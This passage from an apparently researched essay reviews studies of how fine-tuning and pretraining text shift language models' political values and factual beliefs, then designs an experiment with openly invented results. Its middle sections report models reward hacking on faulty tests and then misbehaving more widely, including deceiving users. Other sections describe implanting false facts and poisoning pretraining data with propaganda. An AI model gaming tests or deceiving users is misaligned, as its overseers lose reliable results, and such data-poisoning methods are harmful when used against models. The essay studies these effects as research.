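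New beliefs could explain some of this. A model trained to believe that people respond strongly to tax incentives might also expect criminals to respond strongly to punishment. That explanation fails for a second group of training sets, in which the model answered 100 casual questions about music as a fan of either country or pop, indie and hip-hop. A preference for country music has no bearing on firearms policy, yet on survey questions about guns from 2020, the country-music model scored −0.23 and the other +0.23.

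Source inference explains the result better than commentary, which is also a poor explanation even though some of the country fan's answers contain moral judgements, such as a preference for lyrics that "aren't filthy". Musical taste and views on guns go together among the people whose writing the model learned from, so a model that has inferred what kind of person gives these answers can supply that person's other opinions. Another set, written in the voice of a classical-music snob, moved answers about relationships to the right (−0.19) and answers about the environment slightly to the left (+0.08). An inference about a particular sort of professor might move answers in both directions, which a general push to the right would not do.

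Source inference may not fully explain these results. The researchers gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. Left-leaning economics examples produced roughly 70% of the average shift that fine-tuning did, but right-leaning ones produced almost no shift outside economics. Fine-tuning may have weakened earlier training that discouraged right-leaning or offensive answers. Asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the original model never gave an answer that the judge rated extreme. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave such answers 28% of the time, and the country-music model 51% of the time.

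Some of the shifts were also easy to weaken. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, the leftward shift fell by about half, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten categories.

### Why balanced answers moved the model

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by about 0.05 on average across the ten categories. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. If so, a developer can shift a model's political leaning with text that most readers would call fair.

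But part of the shift probably comes from style. The researchers repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-3 12B, which started at 0.58 on the political scale. The right-leaning economics set brought it to 0.54 and the balanced one to 0.52, so the balanced answers moved it further right than the partisan ones. Plain scientific answers about food safety, which have no obvious political slant, brought it to 0.55. A likelier explanation than political content is that dry, neutral text moves a model that starts left of centre towards the middle.

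A comparison within GPT-4.1 also suggests that style matters. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone without changing their content, the shift caused by training on the balanced set almost disappeared. The shift shrank by more than a third for the right-leaning set and by about a sixth for the left-leaning set. Content therefore has its own effect, but an experimenter who compares a trained model only with the original model will mistake some effects of style for effects of content.

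### Accurate facts in a wellness magazine's voice

Two of the training sets help test whether true statements can change a model's attitudes. For the first, the researchers wrote accurate, technical answers to 100 questions about food safety. They then rewrote those answers in the tone of a polished wellness publication, contrasting "pure" food with "compromised" food but keeping the claims accurate. A third version, the exception mentioned above, gave false pseudoscientific answers.

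The other set contained 50 answers about dietary supplements. Research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range studied. But the answers stressed the findings that favoured a product, used the confident tone of a salesperson and ended by inviting the customer to buy.

The researchers tested the trained models in several ways. In one test, users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and the judge scored how firmly the model objected, from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (full objection). Other tests measured extreme content in answers to provocative questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of answers to open questions that were extreme.

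| Test | Original model | Accurate, plain | Accurate, wellness tone | Supplement advice | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to dangerous plans | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Hard-right content | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Hard-left content | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Extreme answers to open questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 69% |

The judge also scored how credulous the food-safety models were, from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1. On health questions the original model scored 0.10, the plain version 0.04 and the wellness version 0.59. On history and archaeology, which none of the training answers covered, the scores were 0.11, 0.03 and 0.46.

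The model learned no falsehoods from the wellness answers, so false beliefs can't have caused its credulity. A better explanation is source inference, in which the model infers what kind of person wrote the text. People who write about food in this way may be more likely to take odd ideas about the pyramids seriously. So a change of voice alone can alter a model's factual answers as well as its values.

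How much the answers changed is less certain. The judge's scale runs from scientific to "wellness-coded", so a model could score higher by writing about history in a breathless but accurate way. This probably happened to some extent, because the score also rose from 0.34 to 0.61 on the questions about hobbies. The objection test is harder to fail through tone alone, and the drop on that test was smaller. The two accurate versions also differed in more than tone. In a printed example, the plain answer names three species of bacteria and a mathematical model of their growth, while the wellness answer leaves these out and adds advice about using a thermometer.

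The supplement set is the closest the experiment comes to selective coverage. The model trained on it objected less to dangerous plans than the original model did, and it validated one user's decision to stop taking antipsychotics. But the sales talk alone could have caused this. The wellness answers didn't promote a product, and the model trained on them scored almost the same on the objection test (0.58 against 0.59). A model trained on right-leaning business advice, unrelated to health, scored lower than either, at 0.51. The supplement model produced more hard-right content than the wellness model, but the sales talk could also explain that difference.

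Two more training sets would have helped. One would present the same selection of supplement findings in plain prose, and the other would present all the findings, favourable and unfavourable, in the salesperson's voice. If the model's objections weakened only after training on the second set, the selection of facts would not be the cause.

### Sports teams and a failed prediction

One failed prediction is also a problem for source inference. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from either the American South or coastal states. Each training set had just under 100 examples of the question "What's your favorite sports team?" answered with a team name. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

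Both models' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. Both models supported abortion, and both supported gun rights more than the original did. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while the trained models sometimes gave 1. When asked to explain a rating of 1, the southern model sometimes defended it, sometimes argued for marriage equality, and sometimes said it had meant 9.

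Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any. Another suggestion is that the models had become less coherent and were partly producing noise. Either would explain why the two models changed in much the same way.

The country-music experiment may have had a different result because its training text revealed more about the writer's politics. A paragraph about what children should listen to is a stronger clue than "Clemson football". The two studies also used different models, and Terry asked only nine questions, so the disagreement isn't decisive. It does show that a change on unrelated topics is weak evidence of source inference unless the model's answers move toward the presumed author's views and the model can explain them coherently.

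### Implanting a false event

Music and food safety have little to do with political events. Synthetic document fine-tuning can get closer, because it lets a researcher change a model's account of one event. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed the right to abortion from the state constitution. To implant the opposite result, a researcher would have a language model write thousands of documents that treat the amendment's passage as fact, such as news reports of the count and textbook passages on state politics. She would then train the target model to predict the text of those documents, as in pretraining.

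This false result would suit a test of values because people on both sides of the abortion debate can agree on who won a vote. If a model has only acquired a new belief, it should revise its estimate of public opinion in Kansas but not its view of whether abortion should be legal. A change in that view would suggest commentary or source inference. The documents could easily include commentary, though, since a report of the count that quotes only celebrating campaigners implies that the result was good.

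In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested how deeply models hold implanted beliefs. They trained 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact, then checked whether each model would use the fact in a practical task, infer its consequences, rely on it in a rough numerical estimate, contradict a question that assumed the truth, and stick to it when a user objected. Models trained on documents were more likely to stick to the fact under objections than models that only had it in their prompt.

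None of those tests includes a question about whether the implanted event was good or bad, so they would not detect a change in values. Such questions would be easy to add to a study of this kind. Researchers could question the Kansas model before and after training about abortion law and about an invented state whose voters face the same choice.

Fine-tuning has side effects that could distort the results. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on one narrow subject leaves traces in a model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text. For example, after a model was trained on false facts about cake baking, its internal activity showed traces of culinary words while it processed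 random web pages. The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training set mostly removed it, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. Some of the spread to unrelated topics in small fine-tuning experiments may therefore be an artefact of narrow training.

### When stated approval doesn't carry over

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic document fine-tuning to try to change a model's attitude toward reward hacking, then measured the resulting attitude. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also behave badly in unrelated settings, for instance by helping with harmful requests or deceiving users. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

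The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The training appeared to work, since the model approved of reward hacking more than the original did when asked directly, when working on related tasks, when debating an opponent and when judging its own attempts.

Then they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, so that the model learned to cheat. The cheating led to wider misbehaviour, which should not have happened if the model had really come to treat cheating as harmless. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, while models that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five. Telling models in the prompt during reinforcement learning that cheating was fine in this case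 did prevent the wider misbehaviour in models that hadn't seen the documents.

A second set of documents had the intended effect. These documents described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, a link the original model didn't make. After the model trained on them learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents of this kind can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, at least at the scale they tried.

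The study's documents argue for an evaluation instead of reporting events, so it tests the effects of commentary rather than news coverage. It also used only one model and one training environment. Still, it gives reason for caution about any experiment that measures attitudes only by asking, because a model that calls B's strikes unjustified after fine-tuning may not apply that verdict in other settings. The finding also suggests, but does not show, that one-sided text would have more lasting effects on a model's view of an obscure war than on its view of a famous one, about which it has already learned much more.

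### What role-playing models treat as true

If source inference makes a model answer as someone else would, its own account of the facts might not change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with probes trained on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

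Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, using 300 examples per character. The models identified themselves as the character in 98% of answers. They also made claims that the character would have accepted but that we now know to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". Yet the probe's score for such claims rose by only 0.05. When a user challenged the claims, the models maintained them only 14% of the time, and often backed down while staying in character.

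Emergent misalignment produced different results. After the researchers trained the same base model on narrowly harmful data, the probe's scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. The model defended 56% of all the false statements it made in this part of the study and reasoned consistently from 82% of them. A more thorough method of character training, which included having the model describe itself in the role, produced an intermediate rise of 0.12 on the probe, but the model defended 62% of its false statements.

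Fine-tuning can change a model's expressed views a lot while hardly changing what it represents as true, and in other cases it changes both. If a fine-tuned model denies a massacre, an evaluator can't tell from the answer alone whether the denial is a performance or a factual skew. Even training on data that never mentions an atrocity can affect whether a model treats it as real. Sturgeon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained on insecure computer code.

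The probes may track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true, and a statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. A statement that endorses a tyrant is evaluative or mixed, so it is unclear what its truth score means. Scores for denials of atrocities are easier to interpret. Nobody seems to have run such probes on the models that Graham and colleagues trained. Doing so would help show whether the economics lessons changed more than the models' voice.

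### Changing how much pretraining text concerns AI

All the experiments so far start from a finished model and add a little text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead varied the text across the whole of pretraining, which makes theirs the nearest controlled test of what a corpus's composition does. Their subject was writing about AI systems. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

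- a baseline trained on ordinary web text
- a model trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out
- a model with added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs misbehave
- a model with the same amount of added text in which AIs behave well

The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it a good and a bad course of action. They based one set of questions on the same scenarios as the added documents and kept another set separate. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

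| Training text | Same scenarios as the documents | Separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

The composition of the corpus clearly affected the models' behavior, even after post-training. At that stage, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline, when both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. But stories of misbehaving AIs made little difference to the base model, and none on the separate scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on those stories chose the bad option less often than the baseline, which we would not expect if models simply copied whatever appears most in their training data.

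The results may not carry over to political events. A model that learns how AIs usually behave learns about the role it is playing and can act on that without changing any standard, whereas learning how side B usually behaves gives it no such reason to change its verdicts. The added documents also include the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option in each story, so they combine events with commentary. The filter likewise removed facts and opinions together. To isolate the effect of coverage, Tice and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the same stories without the reasons.

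## An experiment that separates coverage from commentary

Political scientists have long asked whether one-sided news changes people's values or only their beliefs. Some of their experiments would be fairly easy to repeat on a language model, and the results give some idea of what to measure and what can go wrong.

### What studies of people found

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that they recruited registered voters who watched Fox for at least 500 minutes a month and CNN for less than 30. About 92% called themselves Republicans. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of the 763 viewers in the experiment received $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox, and the other 459 kept their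 usual viewing habits. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla study what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains it as networks reporting or omitting information depending on whether it helps their side, which is close to selective coverage.

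The switch to CNN changed viewers' perceptions of current events and their knowledge of the candidates' positions. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the paid viewers also became more supportive of voting by mail and more negative about Donald Trump and other Republican politicians. Their party identification and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing didn't shift.

New facts could explain the lower opinion of Trump, if viewers judged him by the same standards as before but had learned of more failings. CNN's commentary could also explain it, because the networks differ in how they discuss events as well as in which events they cover. The experiment can't separate these explanations. But some attitudes didn't change, so it's unlikely that viewers simply adopted the politics of a typical CNN viewer.

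Other researchers have supplied a fact with little or no commentary. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, report seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, in which some respondents saw the true size of the immigrant population, which Americans tend to overestimate. In an earlier study that Sides describes in Good Authority, Americans put the foreign-born share at 28% when it was 12%. The information changed respondents' beliefs but didn't consistently change their attitudes to immigration. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among people whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected, as Sides recounts in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018).

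Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, got a similar result with fact-checks of Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected beliefs about welfare use by Mexican immigrants and again found only a muted effect on attitudes.

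Beliefs may still affect attitudes even when a correction doesn't change them. A correction can change an attitude only if the attitude depends on the corrected fact. A person who opposes immigration because of its effect on wages, for example, has little reason to reconsider on learning that immigrants make up 12% of the population. A model's verdicts might likewise not depend on death tolls, so before training it on selected tolls, an evaluator should change the toll in a prompt and check that its verdicts change.

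People can also agree on the facts and still interpret them differently. Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, questioned the same people repeatedly during the Iraq war. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, but partisans interpreted those facts in predictably different ways, and these interpretations drove their opinions of the government's handling of the war. Better-informed partisans were better at using interpretations to defend their existing views.

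"Interpretation" here covers both facts and values. Whether a given number of dead soldiers is a heavy loss is partly a value judgement, but why the invaders found no banned weapons is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. This is another reason to include causes as well as death tolls and dates in the record supplied to a model.

Experiments on models can also measure beliefs, attitudes and uncovered topics separately, but the effects will probably differ in size. Much of the resistance in these studies seems to come from party loyalty, which a base model lacks, although it may reproduce the arguments of loyal partisans. People also don't usually start speaking as a news anchor after watching one for a month, but source inference could lead a model to do something similar. However, an experimenter can give identical copies of a model different news and question each copy many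 times without earlier questions affecting its answers.

### The closest studies of models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on selected true events while controlling the commentary. The closest is *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), which concerns animal welfare. Brazilek and Dunn wrote pairs of short passages on the same topic that differ in one feature of the writing. For example, one passage has "a moral duty" to free an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft where the other has "a protocol" for doing so.

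For each of ten features, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another copy on 100 passages without it. They repeated this with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of a training run, and used two base models. To score a copy, they compared the probabilities it gave to two endings for each of 50 prompts. One ending favours animal welfare, while the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion in nearly the same vocabulary. The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered the preference for the ending that favours animal welfare.

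| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| More severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged claims | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts one, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. If that also held for text about wars, commentary would change a model's stance but plain coverage wouldn't.

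The result for severe harm doesn't fit that conclusion well. In the printed example, the animal in one passage is bleeding from deep cuts and struggling to breathe, while in the other it rests with steady breathing. The passages describe different events, and neither contains a moral judgement. Severe harm had the largest effect of any feature on Mistral, where the effects of emotion words and evaluative adjectives had mostly faded. So choosing to report worse events may shift a model's stance without any commentary, though we can't tell from the score whether the model now predicts more suffering or gives suffering more weight.

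In an earlier attempt at the study, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well the trained models predicted text about animal welfare. Two features seemed to have strong effects, but these nearly disappeared once both versions of each passage used the same vocabulary, which suggests the measure mostly reflected word choice. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used a similar measure to compare training on 118 Wikipedia sections edited by animal-welfare advocates with training on 118 control sections, so its fine-tuning test can't show whether the training changed a model's stance.

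Another study used political news but did not train a model. In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B play 50 American citizens who each read five real articles about China for every year from 2005 to 2025. In one version, an "editor" model first removed subjective and provocative language. The simulated citizens' attitudes to China worsened over the period, and the researchers conclude that the subjective language contributed only modestly to the decline.

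This suggests that the events themselves caused most of the drop. But no version had a balanced selection of events, so the models may have been reproducing the fall in American opinion that they associate with those years. Wording does matter in some tests that put texts in the prompt. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different headlines for the same story shifted severity judgements in four model families.

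### Five sets of documents

The experiment starts with one pool of true events. A little-known war is best, because the model will already have few facts about it and training is less likely to contradict what it believes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false outcomes of recent news events where the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and found that this can induce misalignment, or bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. A true report can also contradict a model that has the event wrong, so the evaluator should ask about every event before training and drop those the model answers confidently.

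Suppose she finds 200 strikes by each side and matches them in pairs by toll, target and weapon. The numbers in this design are invented for illustration. For each corpus (set of training documents), she draws 200 strikes and has ten short documents written about each strike. Crossing two choices of events with two kinds of wording gives four corpora of 2,000 documents each.

| | 100 strikes by A, 100 by B | 20 strikes by A, 180 by B |
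|---|---|---|
| No commentary | Balanced, neutral | One-sided, neutral |
| 1,000 sentences condemning B's strikes | Balanced, slanted | One-sided, slanted |

Both slanted corpora contain the same number of condemning sentences. If the researcher condemned every strike by B instead, the one-sided corpus would contain almost twice as much commentary as the balanced one, and she couldn't tell whether the difference in coverage or the difference in the amount of commentary mattered. The neutral corpora replace each condemning sentence with a plain one of the same length, for example about the weather or the road.

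A fifth corpus, the control, has 2,000 documents of equal length in the same plain style on a nonpolitical subject, such as bridge repairs. She needs it because training itself has side effects, such as the effects of style in Graham and colleagues' experiment. Most of Brazilek and Dunn's Llama models scored below the original model regardless of their training data.

She then remakes the corpora with the sides reversed, so that A's strikes dominate and A receives the condemnation. An effect of the training should reverse too, but a lean the model had before training will not.

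### Removing commentary and clues to the source

It's safer to reduce each event to a list of facts (the date, place, attacker, weapon, target, casualties and any warning) and generate the documents from that list alone than to edit newspaper articles until they sound neutral, because traces of the original wording survive editing. The documents leave out outlets, bylines and quoted officials. They avoid mixed terms, use one agreed spelling for each town, and name the attacker in the same grammatical position whichever side attacked. "A's aircraft bombed the market" and "a blast hit the market" are both true, but the second leaves out the attacker.

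Removing the source shouldn't stop the model from learning the events. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that how credible synthetic documents seemed had little effect on how strongly a model took up an implanted fact, while stating the fact consistently and directly helped considerably. The documents also shouldn't mention AI models. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues could raise or lower a model's tendency to cheat by training it on documents that only discussed that tendency (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

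Next the evaluator checks whether any slant is left. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict from an article's text whether Democratic or Republican politicians had tweeted it. She can adapt this by masking the names of the two sides and training a classifier to tell documents about A's strikes from documents about B's. The classifier should be right about half the time on unseen documents from the neutral corpora, and much more often on those from the slanted ones. If it does well on a neutral corpus, the words it relies on may reveal an innocent difference, such as A's use of drones, or some commentary she missed.

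People should also check the documents, because *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models overestimated how well their own rewrites of partisan news worked on readers. The experimenter can show supporters of each side a sample with the names masked and ask them which side the writer favours. The check should also cover selection, which *Media Bias Detector* (2025) measures separately from tone and political lean in factually accurate news. In the finished corpora, selection should differ between the columns of the table above, and tone should differ between the rows.

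The choice of events is still a clue to the source, and the evaluator can't remove that clue without removing the selective coverage. She has to use the model's answers to detect whether it inferred the source.

### Six outcomes and what each route predicts

She puts the same questions to every trained copy:

- **Recall of events:** signed errors and omission rates for each side, including strikes that the corpus left out.
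- **Judgement from own knowledge:** a rating of each side's conduct in the war, with no facts supplied.
- **Judgement with supplied facts:** the same rating after the prompt gives the full record of all 400 strikes.
- **Judgement of fictional events:** ratings of invented strikes by A and B, and by two invented countries.
- **Stated principles:** for example, whether an army may ever bomb a crowded market.
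- **Unrelated political topics:** subjects such as income tax, with no factual link to the war.

She should choose the unrelated topics before training. To find them, she can ask the original model to answer as a supporter of A and then as a supporter of B. Source inference would show on the topics where the two sets of answers differ most.

The next table gives the predictions for the three routes from coverage to judgement. Each prediction is a difference from the control corpus.

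| Outcome | New beliefs, same values | Standard learned from commentary | Source inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of events | Omits more of A's strikes after one-sided selection | No lean if the selection is balanced | May play down A's strikes even when the corpus reports them |
| Judgement from own knowledge | Harsher on B | Harsher on B | Harsher on B |
| Judgement with the full record | No difference | Still harsher on B | Still harsher on B |
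| Invented strikes by A and B | No difference if the prompt gives every relevant fact | Harsher on B | Harsher on B |
| Invented countries | No difference | Harsher on both if the model learned to condemn strikes in general | Changes only if A's supporters judge strangers differently |
| Stated principles | No change | May become stricter | Move towards the principles of A's supporters |
| Unrelated topics | No change | No change | Move towards the views of A's supporters |

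Most bias tests have a model judge events from its own knowledge, which can't show whether a shift in its judgements comes from changed beliefs or changed values. The main way to tell them apart is to give the model the full record of the events. The shift should then disappear if only the model's beliefs changed, and remain if its values did.

That test works only if the model accepts the record. Sutradhar and Roger found that their original model showed belief in false facts from the prompt at a rate of 0.09. Training on 100 other facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. A model should accept true reports about an obscure war more readily than false facts, but the evaluator still has to check that it does, and could train every copy in the same way to accept supplied facts.

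The condemning sentences also need care, because commentary can convey beliefs. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), the training shifted six models' choices by 14 to 23 points towards the belief implied by the reactions, in kinds of situation that the training hadn't covered. Calling a strike "yet another outrage" implies that there were many before it, while "This strike was wrong" implies much less.

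### Choosing the training, the scale and the number of runs

Pretraining from scratch most closely matches how selective coverage reaches a real model, but it is expensive, and a model small enough to afford may give useless ratings. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows one way to test such a model without ratings. It pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text biased towards one of two entities, then compared the probability of a sentence favouring that entity with the probability of the same sentence with the names swapped, a test that works even if the model can't hold a conversation.

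Fine-tuning takes little compute and works on capable models, but the effects of narrow training can spread to unrelated topics, which would look like source inference. A reasonable compromise is to continue pretraining a capable base model, with the war documents scattered through a much larger amount of ordinary text. She can then repeat the most important comparison, between the two neutral corpora, with small models trained from scratch.

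She should test each copy before and after identical post-training that never mentions the war. Tice and colleagues found that differences from pretraining persisted through post-training, but such differences may not show in the models' answers. When Tam pushed the internal activity of a base model and its post-trained version in a partisan direction, her probe's scores moved equally in both, but only the base model's text became partisan. So if the gap between A's and B's answers disappears after post-training, the two copies may still differ internally.

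The evaluator should also vary the size of the skew. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of models on document sets in which 10% to 100% of the documents gave a false version of a fact. The evaluator could similarly add corpora in which B carried out 60% or 75% of the reported strikes. If new beliefs cause the harsher verdicts, recall should become less accurate and verdicts harsher together as B's share rises. If verdicts become much harsher at 60% while recall hardly changes, that would suggest source inference.

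For statistical purposes the sample consists of training runs, and asking one copy the same question a thousand times doesn't enlarge it. Each run should have a new seed and a new draw of strikes from the pool. Suppose the gap between the ratings of B and A varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and she trains five copies on each corpus. The effect of coverage compares ten copies with ten, so its standard error is

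0.4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.18,

and its 95% interval extends about 0.4 points either way. That requires 25 runs with the control, or 45 if she also trains on the four war corpora with the sides reversed. It's enough to detect an effect of one point, but not one of 0.2.

### Reading an invented set of results

In this invented example, each gap is B's rating minus A's, so a positive number means the model judges B more harshly. The first row instead gives A's omission rate minus B's. The last row uses a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the view typical of A's supporters.

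| Outcome | Control | Balanced, neutral | One-sided, neutral | Balanced, slanted | One-sided, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission gap, in percentage points | 1 | 2 | 46 | 1 | 47 |
| Gap from own knowledge | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Gap with the full record | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gap for invented strikes by A and B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average rating of invented countries' strikes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
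| Agreement that no army may bomb a market | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Views on income tax | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The evaluator first checks the omission gap to see whether the coverage changed the copies' beliefs as intended. Copies trained on one-sided selection omit far more of A's strikes, and commentary barely changes this. If every omission gap had been near zero, she could have learned nothing about values from the other results.

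She then calculates both effects on "judgement from own knowledge". One-sided selection adds 1.6 points when the wording is neutral (1.6 − 0.0) and 1.5 when it is slanted (2.4 − 0.9), an average coverage effect of 1.55. Commentary adds 0.9 and 0.8 points, an average of 0.85.

When the model is given the full record, the effect of coverage falls to 0.1, while the effect of commentary stays at 0.7. Coverage made the model rate B more harshly by changing its account of what happened. Commentary left a double standard that correct facts don't remove, and the results for invented strikes confirm this. The ratings for invented countries didn't change, so the model hasn't become stricter about strikes in general. Its answers on income tax didn't change either, which is evidence against source inference.

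The interval around 0.1 runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so a modest effect of coverage on values remains possible. The model changed its verdicts on B without changing its stated principle, so an evaluator who had asked only about principles would have missed the double standard.

Suppose she repeats the experiment with another war. When given the full record, models trained on the one-sided neutral corpus still show a gap of 0.7, while those trained on the balanced neutral corpus show none. With five copies of each, the interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 1.3. Views on income tax have moved 0.3 towards those of A's supporters, give or take 0.6. These results don't establish that selective coverage changed the model's values, even though the training text contained no commentary. The model may instead have discounted the record, filled in facts that the record left open, or imitated a writer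 who sympathises with A.

After each copy gives its verdict, she first asks it how many people each side killed. If the copies give the same totals as the record, they probably haven't discounted the record. She then asks how likely each side was to have warned residents before its strikes. Suppose the copies say 60% for A and 20% for B, though the true rates are equal, and the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when she adds the warnings to the record. This fall shows that part of the apparent change in values was a factual assumption. She can measure the fall more precisely than either gap because the same copies answered both times.

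The remaining 0.3 could be a real double standard, source inference or chance. To measure it to within 0.2 points, she would need about 31 copies per corpus instead of five. If the 0.3 held up and views on income tax still hadn't clearly moved, a double standard would be the more likely explanation, but only if A's supporters have distinctive views on income tax.
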